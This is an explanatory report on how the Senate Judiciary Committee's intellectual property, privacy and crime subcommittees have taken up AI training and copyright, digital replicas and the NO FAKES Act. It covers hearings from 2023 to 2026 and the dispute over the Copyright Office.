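# AI copyright and likeness in the Senate Judiciary Committee: the intellectual property, privacy and crime subcommittees

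## The three subcommittees and what each is responsible for

The Committee on the Judiciary is a standing committee of the United States Senate. Its 22 members oversee the Department of Justice, vet the president's nominees for federal judgeships, and handle bills on criminal law, immigration, antitrust and intellectual property. The committee does part of this work through subcommittees, of which it had seven in 2025 and 2026. Three of them have held hearings since 2023 on whether AI companies may use copyrighted works, and people's voices and faces, without permission:

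- the Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (the IP panel), which Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, chaired in 2025 and 2026;
- the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (the privacy panel), which Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired in 2023 and 2024, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, from 2025;
- the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism (the crime panel), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has chaired since 2025.

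AI training raises copyright questions because companies have to copy large collections of text, images or sound, which they run a model over to adjust it. Digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person, raise separate questions about the use of voices and faces. Copyright doesn't protect a voice or face as such, so a singer whose voice has been cloned has to seek protection elsewhere, mostly in state law.

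Whether the copying is legal depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 and could settle the dispute by amending that statute. The section lists a few typical purposes, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and gives courts four factors to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and how far it transforms the original; the nature of the copied work, with a novel getting more protection than a table of facts; how much of the work the user took; and how the copying affects the market for the original. No single factor is decisive, and judges weigh them case by case. The factors are easy to apply to a quotation in a book review but hard to apply to copying whole libraries to train a model that can itself write prose. In that case,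 the amount taken counts against the company, the purpose may count in its favor, and the two sides disagree about what qualifies as harm to the market.

Judging by the subcommittees' names, most work on AI copyright and likeness belongs to the intellectual property subcommittee, but the committee's rules make it easy for the other two to hold hearings on it. The privacy subcommittee held the hearing on AI and journalism in January 2024 and the one on deepfakes in May 2025, and the crime subcommittee held the one on pirated books in July 2025.

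### How a subject reaches a subcommittee

Rule XXV of the Senate's Standing Rules assigns subjects to each committee, and paragraph 1(m) gives the Judiciary Committee patents, copyrights and trademarks, among other subjects. The committee decides how to divide these among subcommittees and does so again every two years, with each new Congress, so a subcommittee lasts two years unless it is renewed. In February 2025 the chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), Dick Durbin of Illinois, named the subcommittees and their members in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. The agenda for the committee's February 6 meeting, in LegiPlex's *Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), lists the "designation of subcommittees" alongside the committee's budget and rules.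 There were six subcommittees in 2019, eight in 2023 and seven in 2025.

Under Rule VII of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Committee on the Judiciary, Rules of Procedure* for 2025 and 2026, the chair of the full committee refers each bill or other matter to "the appropriate Subcommittee or Subcommittees" or keeps it in the full committee. The chair can therefore send one bill to two subcommittees. The chair and ranking member can agree on a different arrangement, or a majority of the committee can vote for one.

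In practice the full committee seems to keep most bills. LegiList's *Judiciary Committee* page lists 536 bills for the 2025–26 Congress, while its *Privacy, Technology, and the Law Subcommittee* page lists none. LegiList is a third-party tracker, so its count of zero may be missing some referrals.

Subcommittees, then, mostly hold hearings, which have few requirements and don't need a bill. The committee announces the hearing a week ahead, witnesses submit written statements, and one senator is enough of a quorum to take sworn testimony. A subcommittee chair who wants to question an AI company about its training data can invite it to testify, but forcing it to appear requires a subpoena. Under Rule IX, only the chair of the full committee can issue one, with either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote.

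A markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate, is much harder to hold. A majority of the committee, 12 of its 22 members, must be physically present, and most of those present must vote yes. Any member can delay a bill for a week. If someone objects to ending debate, the chair needs 12 votes to end it, including at least one from the minority, so the 12 Republicans of 2025 could not do it alone. Subcommittees can vote a bill out without a meeting, which is called polling, but every member of the subcommittee must consent to polling, and the bill goes only to the full committee.

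Rule VII also allows any member of the committee to sit with any subcommittee at its hearings and other meetings, but only the subcommittee's own members may vote. Hearings usually involve no votes, so a visiting member's main disadvantage there is having no control over the agenda.

The rules don't list each subcommittee's subjects or require hearings to stay within such a list. The lists come from the committee's web pages and senators' press releases, and chairs can interpret them broadly.

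### The three jurisdiction statements

The intellectual property subcommittee has the shortest list of responsibilities, and it has hardly changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page from 2006 gives four items: intellectual property laws, "including those affecting patents, copyrights and trademarks"; oversight of the Patent and Trademark Office; oversight of the Copyright Office; and the intellectual property side of international trade. The subcommittee's later statement has the same four. The Office of Senator Thom Tillis (2019) added trade secrets in its summary when Tillis first became chair. The list covers AI training without mentioning AI, because training involves copying, which is a copyright question, and the Copyright Office advises Congress on copyright. The subcommittee still exercises its oversight role, and on May 12, 2026 it took testimony from Shira Perlmutter, the Register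 of Copyrights, at the hearing listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Copyright Office* (2026).

The 2013 version of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Privacy, Technology and the Law* page lists the privacy subcommittee's responsibilities. The first four items cover how companies collect, protect, use and share personal and commercial information, with online advertising and social networks as examples. The fifth is "Privacy implications of new or emerging technologies." Read strictly, this item covers AI only where AI affects privacy. A newspaper's complaint that a chatbot was trained on its archive would be hard to fit into the list.

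By 2024 the panel's leaders were describing a wider jurisdiction. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a September 2024 press release from the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the panel's chair, lists legal questions about technology and social networks, including online civil rights and privacy, as well as "the impacts of new or emerging technologies." That last phrase no longer includes the word "privacy," so it covers nearly anything an AI company does, including training on copyrighted work. The press release has no standing as a rule, but it matches what the panel was doing. By late July 2023 the Judiciary Committee had held five AI hearings that year, two of them in the privacy panel, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The hearing announced in September 2024 was the panel's sixth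 on AI in that Congress.

The Judiciary Committee also shares responsibility for commercial data with other committees. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Data Privacy* page lists Blackburn as chair of a second subcommittee, the Commerce Committee's subcommittee for consumer protection, technology and data privacy.

The crime subcommittee has by far the longest list of responsibilities, and copyright is not on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's January 2017 version has 14 items. It starts with oversight of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the FBI and eight other parts of the department. It then covers sentencing, youth violence, victims' rights, the Secret Service, prisons, parole, counterterrorism, encryption policy, export licensing and espionage law. LegiStorm's *Senate Judiciary Committee Criminal Justice and Counterterrorism Subcommittee*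 reproduces part of the same list under the name the subcommittee used from 2021 to 2024.

The crime subcommittee can take up copyright because its list of responsibilities includes the Criminal Division, which prosecutes willful infringement for commercial gain, a federal crime. A hearing on AI companies and pirated books therefore fits the list as long as the chair frames it around whether anyone broke criminal law. A hearing on whether training on lawfully bought books is fair use would fit much less well. Hawley had read the subcommittee's remit broadly before. When he first became its chair in 2019, a statement from his office included "the millions of Americans who trust internet giants with their personal data" among the people the subcommittee should protect, though none of the 14 items on the list covers personal data held by internet companies.

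Voices and likenesses do not appear in any of the three subcommittees' lists of responsibilities. People who think of a voice as property will want the intellectual property subcommittee to handle digital replicas, while those who think of it as personal information will prefer the privacy subcommittee. A parent tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money might reasonably want the crime subcommittee to handle them.

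### Panels that come and go

The committee has dropped and later revived two of the three panels. It dropped the IP panel in 2007, the year Patrick Leahy of Vermont became chairman, and no subcommittee had intellectual property in its name for the next twelve years. Leahy created the privacy panel in February 2011 and made Al Franken of Minnesota its chair. Its remit already included social networking sites and "the privacy implications of emerging technologies", according to *Chairman Leahy Announces New Subcommittee on Privacy and Technology* (2011), a notice from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

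In 2019, under a new chairman, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced its privacy subcommittee with one on intellectual property. The committee's roster for that Congress lists an IP subcommittee but no privacy subcommittee. Durbin became chairman in 2021 and revived the privacy subcommittee under Chris Coons of Delaware. *Sen. Coons to lead Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a remit worded much like the old one. At a hearing that April, Durbin said he had been "pleased to reconstitute" the subcommittee (Rev transcript, 2021). The crime subcommittee has continued throughout, under several names.

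Three of those four changes came in the year a new chairman took over the full committee. Senators have also moved between panels and taken their interests along:

| Panel | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP | Tillis (R); Coons (D) | Leahy (D); Tillis (R) | Coons (D); Tillis (R) | Tillis (R); Adam Schiff (D) |
| Privacy | no panel | Coons (D); Ben Sasse (R) | Blumenthal (D); Hawley (R) | Blackburn (R); Amy Klobuchar (D) |
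| Crime | Hawley (R); Sheldon Whitehouse (D) | Cory Booker (D); Tom Cotton (R) | Booker (D); Cotton (R) | Hawley (R); Durbin (D) |

*The chair comes first in each cell, then the ranking member.*

Hawley was the ranking member of the privacy subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 and worked with Blumenthal on its AI hearings. After Republicans won the Senate, Blackburn became chair of that subcommittee, and Hawley returned to the crime subcommittee as its chair, bringing his interest in AI companies with him.

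### Who sits where

The February 2025 roster gives each of the three panels 11 seats, six Republican and five Democratic. The same people fill many of the 33 seats.

The privacy and crime panels shared seven members: Republicans Blackburn, Graham, Hawley and John Cornyn, and Democrats Klobuchar, Coons and Blumenthal. The IP and privacy panels shared four (Blackburn, Ashley Moody, Schiff and Coons), and the IP and crime panels shared three (Blackburn, Katie Britt and Coons). Blackburn and Coons sat on all three. Twenty-one senators held the three panels' 33 seats, and they included every member of the committee except Grassley.

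AI hearings in the crime and privacy subcommittees draw on mostly the same senators. The IP subcommittee overlaps less, with eight members who do not sit on the crime subcommittee. Hawley is not on the IP subcommittee. Under Rule VII, he could sit in on its copyright hearings but could not vote there, and he could not call a hearing because he was not its chair.

The one relevant roster change came in July 2026, when Graham, who sat on both the privacy and crime panels, died (Sivak, 2026, *Mike Lee says Judiciary chairmanship ‘hard to turn down’*). Darline Graham, the new senator from South Carolina, joined the full committee on July 21. POPVOX's *Judiciary* roster lists the same chairs and ranking members for the panels as in February 2025.

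Unlike the Senate, the House of Representatives gives copyright and technology to a single Judiciary subcommittee, the Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, which Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired in 2025 and 2026. "Artificial Intelligence" joined the name in 2025, but the House Judiciary Committee's page *Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet* already listed copyright and information technology together in 2014. A House member who wants to hold a hearing on AI training therefore has an obvious place to do it. As in the Senate, crime has a separate subcommittee, described on the committee's page *The Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance*, which could hold a hearing on piracy as a crime.

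### What changes in January 2027

All three chairs will lose their posts when the new Congress meets. Tillis did not run for re-election in 2026 and is leaving the Senate. Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee on November 3 and has to resign from the Senate to take office, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Hawley will stay but will be in the minority, because Democrats won control of the Senate in the same election. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, put the new majority at 56 seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

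The full committee will have a new chair as well. Durbin is retiring, and Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who sits on the IP panel, plans to succeed him, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Party conferences choose committee chairs, usually giving the most weight to seniority. If Whitehouse becomes chair, he will have the power to refer bills and could redraw the subcommittees, as new chairmen did in 2007, 2019 and 2021.

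Another law firm, K&L Gates, expected in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) that members would settle many committee posts informally in the ten weeks after November 10. Schiff, the IP panel's ranking member, is an obvious candidate for its chair and has also taken a post in the party leadership. But the current rules do not guarantee the chair to a panel's senior Democrat. Under Rule VII, the committee treats a subcommittee as new whenever its chair changes, and seniority on it "shall not necessarily apply."

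## Copyright hearings in the intellectual property and privacy subcommittees

The intellectual property subcommittee took up AI training before the privacy subcommittee did. Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, dates its leaders' interest to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Coons and Tillis asked the Copyright Office what work it planned on AI. With Coons as chair in 2023, the two held a hearing on AI and patents in June and one on AI and copyright on July 12. Six months later, the privacy subcommittee took up much the same question with different witnesses, asking whether AI companies need permission to train on other people's work and whether they should pay for it.

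### The IP panel's hearing of July 2023

Coons opened the hearing by playing a song about AI to the tune of "New York, New York." ChatGPT had written the words and another program had imitated Frank Sinatra's voice, with the rights holders' permission. The official record, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists five witnesses: two from companies that build image generators, a law professor, an artist and a record company's lawyer.

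Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, faced the hardest questions. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on about 2 billion images filtered from an open dataset of 5 billion. When Coons asked whether the company paid the images' owners, Brooks talked about the size of the dataset. Hirono pressed him, and he answered more plainly that there was "no arrangement in place" for the initial training. Brooks argued that the company didn't need one because the training was fair use. He said a model looks for patterns across billions of images and doesn't store them, much as a person might visit a gallery to learn to draw. Owners could opt out of future training, and Stability had received such requests for more than 160 million images.

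Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, made the legal argument more carefully. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and abstractions free for anyone to use. Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works to build search engines and plagiarism detectors because those systems extracted information from the copies without passing the original expression on to readers. Sag called this "non-expressive use" and said most AI training qualified, provided a model's outputs don't resemble its inputs too closely. A company whose model reproduces its training data would have a much weaker defense. On this view, Congress had little to do beyond clarifying existing law, and strict new rules would push developers overseas.

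Blackburn asked about a harm that Sag's test leaves out, in which a model copies nobody's picture but produces work that replaces the people it learned from. Blackburn thought this should count against fair use, and cited *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled two months earlier for a photographer whose picture Warhol had used as the basis for a portrait. Sag disagreed that competition alone was the test, since courts had let software companies take apart a rival's program to build a competing one, provided the new program contained none of the rival's protected expression.

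This disagreement matters because artists mostly fear replacement, and a model can replace them without reproducing any particular picture. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who worked on Marvel's *Doctor Strange* and *Black Panther*, told the panel that almost all of her work had gone into training datasets without her consent. Users had typed her name into image generators thousands of times. Ortiz wanted developers to start again with public domain works and license anything else.

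Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, pointed to streaming services as evidence that licensing on that scale was practical. They take in millions of licensed songs a week, even though each track carries two sets of rights, one in the recording and one in the composition. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, cited Firefly, an image generator that Adobe had trained on its licensed stock photographs. Rao said the approach had taken extra engineering to reach the quality Adobe wanted. Both are favorable cases for licensing, because Adobe already ran a stock photo business and a few large companies control much of the world's commercial music. The text that language models learn from comes from millions of websites, many with owners who would be hard to find.

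Harleston also thought AI companies would negotiate only once they understood they were breaking the law. If he is right, a licensing market depends on someone first settling the fair use question in copyright owners' favor.

The opt-out system drew much criticism. Padilla asked how a finished model could unlearn a picture. Brooks answered that Stability left the picture out when it trained later models, but that a model it had only fine-tuned from an older one might keep what the older one had learned. Harleston pointed out that artists can't opt out if they don't know what a company has already used. Coons asked whether Congress should guarantee an opt-out. Rao said that Congress could require a "Do Not Train" tag to stay attached to a work wherever it went online, and Brooks mentioned the European Union's rule that an opt-out must be machine-readable.

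Coons proposed that any federal framework for AI cover intellectual property and involve the Copyright Office. He also proposed that Congress consider changing copyright law or creating a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the use of their name, voice and likeness. Tillis wanted working groups of creators and companies to find a compromise, and warned that anyone who stayed out and criticized from outside might end up "on the table." He said it would be hard to convince him that Congress should do nothing.

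Coons used most of the last round of questions to ask about a right of publicity, on which there was more agreement. Even Brooks accepted that some legislation on voice imitation might make sense. The panel's leaders published a draft of the NO FAKES Act that October, but no similar draft on training.

Klobuchar, who sat on the privacy panel but not the IP panel, came to the hearing to ask about newspapers. She and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, that would let local news organizations negotiate with online platforms, including AI companies. She said small papers have no general counsel and can't start a major lawsuit on their own.

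### The privacy panel's hearing on journalism

Blumenthal and Hawley came to copyright from a broader worry about technology companies. Their AI series had begun in May 2023 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the witness chair. By the third hearing, on September 12, they had written a framework for a law. In the record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Blumenthal summarized it as follows:

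- companies doing high-risk AI development would need a license;
- an independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them;
- the law would keep China, Russia and other adversaries from using AI to interfere in American democracy or violate human rights;
- companies would have to be open about their models' limits and uses, with watermarks on AI content and access to data for researchers;
- companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public.

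This summary doesn't mention copyright. The "license" in it is the government's permission to develop a risky system, not a copyright owner's permission to copy a work. The framework's openness and liability rules could still help a publisher, and Blumenthal wanted private citizens as well as governments to be able to enforce liability in court. Both senators repeatedly brought up social media, which they thought Congress had left to the companies until it was too late.

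Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but none passed. On December 27, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train models that could reproduce some of them nearly word for word. On January 10, 2024, the privacy panel held its fourth AI hearing, on the future of journalism. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists three news and media executives and one journalism professor as witnesses. No technology company testified that day, although the panel approached copyright through the conduct of such companies. The IP panel had questioned two of them.

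Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *The New Yorker*, *Vogue* and *Wired*, made the most direct request. He wanted Congress to declare that using publishers' work in the training or output of commercial AI models is not fair use, and expected the market to handle the rest. He argued that AI companies had built their products with stolen goods and now used those products to compete with the publishers they had taken from. He said the companies paid for chips, electricity and engineers, and could pay for content too. He argued that Congress should not wait for the courts, because many media companies would go out of business before a case reached the Supreme Court.

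Danielle Coffey spoke for the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of about 2,200 publishers. In October 2023 the alliance had published an analysis of several training datasets, in which it found that news and magazine content had between 5 and almost 100 times the weight it has in a general crawl of the web. The figure matters because developers rely heavily on the argument that no single source makes much difference among trillions of words. The alliance had an interest in the result, and it could study only public datasets, since the leading companies had mostly stopped disclosing theirs. Coffey considered licensing practical because publishers already license their archives to other businesses.

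Curtis LeGeyt, who heads the National Association of Broadcasters, agreed that AI companies were using local stations' reporting without permission or payment, but saw less urgency for a new statute. LeGeyt argued that existing copyright law should be enough and that Congress should step in if the courts decided otherwise. LeGeyt also warned that stations depend on their viewers' trust and can lose it through doctored footage, a danger copyright law doesn't address. In one case, someone had altered a clip of two television anchors' ordinary banter to make it look like a racist and antisemitic rant.

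Jeff Jarvis, then a professor at the City University of New York's journalism school, argued against all three, citing the history of journalism. The first federal copyright law, in 1790, covered maps, charts and books but not newspapers. Two years later, to spread news across the new country, Congress let newspaper editors mail each other their papers for free so that they could reprint one another's stories. Some papers employed a "scissors editor" to clip them. In the 1930s newspaper publishers tried to keep news off the radio, and Jarvis saw the campaign against AI as another attempt by an established industry to protect itself from a newcomer. Journalists read competitors' stories and reuse the facts every day, and they depend on fair use to quote and criticize. Jarvis also warned that if reliable publishers withheld their work, models would learn from worse sources, and that only the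 largest AI companies could afford to license everything.

The history is a good reason to doubt that news has always been property. It is a weaker guide to AI training, because an editor who clipped a rival's story also sent out a paper that the rival could clip. AI companies have little comparable to offer publishers except money. The law has also changed, with Congress extending copyright to newspapers in 1909 and the Supreme Court stopping one news agency in 1918 from systematically taking another's fresh reports. The point about cost is harder to answer, because a payment rule that Google can afford might well shut out a university or a start-up.

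Blumenthal and Hawley sided with the publishers. Blumenthal thought AI companies already had a legal as well as a moral duty to pay. Hawley asked why compensation should stop with publishers when models also take in ordinary people's data. Both also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. They had introduced a bill to do this in June 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it that December. The bill would have done little about copying, because Section 230 already excludes intellectual property claims. It would mainly have helped with other complaints, such as a newspaper's complaint that a chatbot had falsely attributed a story to it.

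The committee did not send the full Senate any bill requiring payment for AI training before that Congress ended. Some publishers made their own arrangements. Condé Nast, for example, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in August 2024. In 2025, after a hearing in the crime subcommittee, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that revived Hawley's idea of a right covering everyone's data.

### The Copyright Office's report and Perlmutter's dismissal

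The IP subcommittee, meanwhile, was waiting for the Copyright Office to finish a study of AI, which it had begun in 2023 and which drew more than 10,000 public comments. The Office sent a progress letter in February 2024 to the House and Senate subcommittees that handle copyright, according to its *Congressional Hearings* page. When Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter testified before the IP subcommittee that November, the Office was still "in the midst of" the study (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2024).

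The Copyright Office published its findings in parts. In July 2024, it called for a federal law on digital replicas. In January 2025, it confirmed that copyright covers only human authorship, so a user is unlikely to hold copyright in the result of a prompt alone. On May 9, 2025, it released the third part, on training, in what it called a pre-publication version.

The Copyright Office concluded in its 107-page report that several stages of training involve acts that need either the owner's permission or a defense such as fair use, and that training is likely to be fair use in some circumstances but not in others. Perlmutter said the answer depends on which works the developer used, where they came from, for what purpose, and with what guardrails on the output. Research and analysis have a strong claim to fair use, but the Office thought that a company goes beyond fair use when it uses huge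 numbers of works commercially to make competing material, especially if it got them illegally. *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, stresses that the report draws no broad conclusion for or against AI companies.

On the question that had divided Blackburn and Sag, the Office said that large numbers of AI-made works could harm the market for the originals, and so count against fair use, even if none of them copied a protected work. It acknowledged that this theory was new, and the first federal judges to consider it, in June 2025, disagreed with each other. The Office also found that licensing markets were emerging in several sectors and recommended giving them time before the government intervened. If the market failed in some area, it said, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which one organization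 licenses works for a class of owners, including those who never joined it.

The Trump administration fired Perlmutter a day after the report came out, according to a Music Business Worldwide article that Currier (2026) quotes. The report may have been the reason. But President Trump had fired Perlmutter's superior, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, on May 8, before the Office released the report. The administration may have been taking over the whole Library, and the Office may have hurried the report out because its staff expected this.

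Perlmutter sued on May 22, 2025, according to the Copyright Society. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, which Perlmutter regards as a legislative branch agency. The administration argues that the Register of Copyrights is an executive officer whom the president may remove. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Perlmutter return to work while the case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and the justices put off a decision until they had ruled on two other dismissals, at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve.

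### The IP panel's hearing of May 2026

Perlmutter was therefore back in office, but only under a temporary court order, when the IP panel called her as its sole witness on May 12, 2026. In her written testimony, she named five subjects as ready for legislation, starting with a federal right against digital replicas. AI training wasn't among them. When Hirono asked whether Congress should hold off on legislating fair use and let the courts develop the law, Perlmutter agreed and said a rule written now would probably be too broad or too narrow, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence as AI and Executive Overreach Dominate Oversight* (2026).

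*US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026), from the Association of Research Libraries, reports that Perlmutter suggested uncertainty about fair use was also encouraging owners and developers to make deals, since neither side could be sure of winning in court. Harleston had told the same panel in 2023 that companies would negotiate only once they knew they were in the wrong. The deals since then support Perlmutter's account, though uncertainty is most useful to owners who can afford to sue. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, counted more than 110 AI copyright lawsuits by the end of May in its roundup *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026).

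Blackburn raised the Warhol ruling again, this time with Perlmutter, a more sympathetic witness. According to IPWatchdog, Perlmutter replied that the decision was highly relevant to AI training because it concerns both whether a use truly transforms the original and how the use affects the original's market. Sag had taken only the first point from the case.

Schiff complained that AI companies train on creators' work without consent or payment to build systems that will replace them in the market. Tillis tried to hold a middle position, saying that the United States was in an AI race with China but "should not be in a race to the bottom," and that without copyright there would be nothing to train on. Schiff promoted the CLEAR Act and Welch the TRAIN Act, which were more modest than Lynch's or Hawley's proposals. Both bills would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used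 their work, which Perlmutter called a "critically important goal."

Senators on the intellectual property subcommittee could get considerable help from the Copyright Office, which has about 450 employees and can study a question for two years, hear from thousands of people and then help a senator's staff draft a bill. But the Office can't decide what is fair use, and on AI training it advised waiting. Blumenthal and Hawley, on the privacy subcommittee, had no such agency to help them and didn't want to wait. They treated training as another case of technology companies taking what they wanted without permission, so they could connect copyright to liability and personal data and speak for people who have never published anything. They gave much less attention to which kinds of copying should need a license, a question the Office had studied for two years.

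Relying on the Office also involves the IP panel in the fight over who controls it. Hirono told Perlmutter that Trump had "tried to illegally fire you," and Padilla described the dismissals of Perlmutter and Hayden as a failed "power grab." CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) reports that the Court left Perlmutter in place for now on June 30. The law firm Lowenstein thought the Office might now publish the final training report, which could help the copyright owners suing AI companies. The administration has kept trying to remove Perlmutter while the appeal continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

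Congress may also change how the Register of Copyrights is appointed. In May 2026 the Committee on House Administration voted 11 to 0 for H.R. 6028, under which Congress would appoint the Librarian of Congress and the president would appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Committee members said they wanted the Copyright Office to stay in the legislative branch, but under the bill a president whose administration has its own views on AI training would choose the official who advises Congress on it.

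## Voice and likeness: the NO FAKES Act and the 2025 deepfakes hearing

The hearings on AI training produced no bill that the committee was ready to approve, but in June 2026 the full committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control computer-generated copies of their voices and faces. The IP panel had held a hearing on the bill in 2024 and the privacy panel had held another in 2025, each chaired by one of the bill's sponsors.

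### The gap between copyright and likeness

Copyright protects works such as songs and photographs, not voices or faces. When someone released a fake Drake and The Weeknd song in 2023, neither singer could claim copyright in how he sounds. Their record companies own the recordings, but section 114 of the Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that merely imitates the sounds of an old one. A photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph, so the person in it can't use copyright to stop a deepfake based on it.

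State law offers some protection, mainly through the right of publicity. States differ on whether the right survives death and whether it covers digital replicas. Tennessee extended its law to AI voice clones in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, but a singer in another state may have much weaker protection.

The NO FAKES Act treats voices and likenesses as property. Its text also classifies it as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so that section would not shield platforms from claims under the bill.

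### How the bill works

The committee's version of the bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The replica must show the person in a performance that never happened, or change a real performance so much that its fundamental character is different. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize replicas of themselves.

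The bill limits what people can do with this right, so that they don't sign away control of their own voice or likeness. A living person can't sell the right but can license it for up to ten years, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. A minor's license can last up to five years, needs a court's approval, and ends when the minor turns 18. Licenses under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas are exempt from these rules.

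Heirs keep the right for ten years after a death. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if the voice or likeness has been in authorized public use during the previous two years. The committee made this easy for the estates of musicians and actors by counting any recording or film that is still commercially available. It also gave the heirs of people who died ten or more years ago a way to register. Elvis Presley's estate could presumably qualify and keep the right until 2047.

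Anyone who makes a replica public without permission is liable if they know it is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. Companies that offer replica-making tools are liable only if they design or market the tool mainly for copying specific, identified people without permission, or if it has little other commercial use. A company that offers a general-purpose voice generator would not be liable even when its customers misuse it. The bill also seems not to cover a scammer who plays a cloned voice to one victim over the phone, because that doesn't make the replica public. Fraud law already covers the scammer, but the victim would gain little from the new right.

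A platform that hosts users' uploads becomes liable only if it has received a proper notice or court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. It must then remove the replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and block later uploads of the same material, which it identifies by a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. It does not otherwise have to search for replicas.

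An uploader who thinks the complaint is wrong can send a counter-notice. If the person depicted doesn't sue, the platform may restore the material after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. This procedure favors the person complaining, who needs only an electronic signature, while the uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary. Either side owes at least $25,000 for a knowingly false statement.

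An individual who violates the right owes $5,000 per work, and a company usually owes $25,000. If the victim's losses plus the violator's profits come to more, the violator owes that amount instead. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply can owe up to $750,000 per work. Labeling the replica as AI-generated is not a defense.

The exceptions cover news, sports, public affairs, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works can use replicas, even with some fictionalization, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. A film about Presley's life could include a digital Presley, but a thriller that cast him in a new role would need his estate's permission. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

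The bill would override state claims over replicas in songs, films and other expressive works, except under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. It also exempts state laws on sexual and election deepfakes, whatever their date. Tennessee would keep the ELVIS Act, and platforms would still have to deal with older laws that vary by state.

### The IP panel's hearing on the draft

The text of the NO FAKES Act has changed a good deal since its sponsors published a draft in October 2023. They introduced bills in 2024, in 2025 and on May 20, 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The IP subcommittee took testimony on April 30, 2024, before the sponsors introduced the first bill.

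Coons presided over the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024). Three of the six witnesses spoke for performers or the music business: the singer FKA twigs, Warner Music's chief executive Robert Kyncl, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, negotiator for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The others were Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, Graham Davies of the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services, and Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego. *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024) describes the hearing as "of existential importance" to the livelihoods of the union's more than 160,000 members.

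Ramsey said at the start of her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2024) that she had come to discuss free speech. Part of the free speech problem was that the draft imposed strict liability, so someone who passed on an unauthorized replica could be liable without knowing it was unauthorized. Tillis acknowledged this in written questions after the hearing and asked whether the bill needed a notice-and-takedown system. Ramsey advised against strict liability in *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (2024). A platform usually can't tell from a video whether the singer in it gave permission. If it is liable for every wrong guess, its safest course is to delete anything doubtful, including lawful parodies.

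Film studios had mixed interests because they employ performers but also make films about real people who might object. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner*, Sheffner (2024) agreed that people should have a remedy "if there is to be a digital-replica right," and insisted that the right come with effective First Amendment protections.

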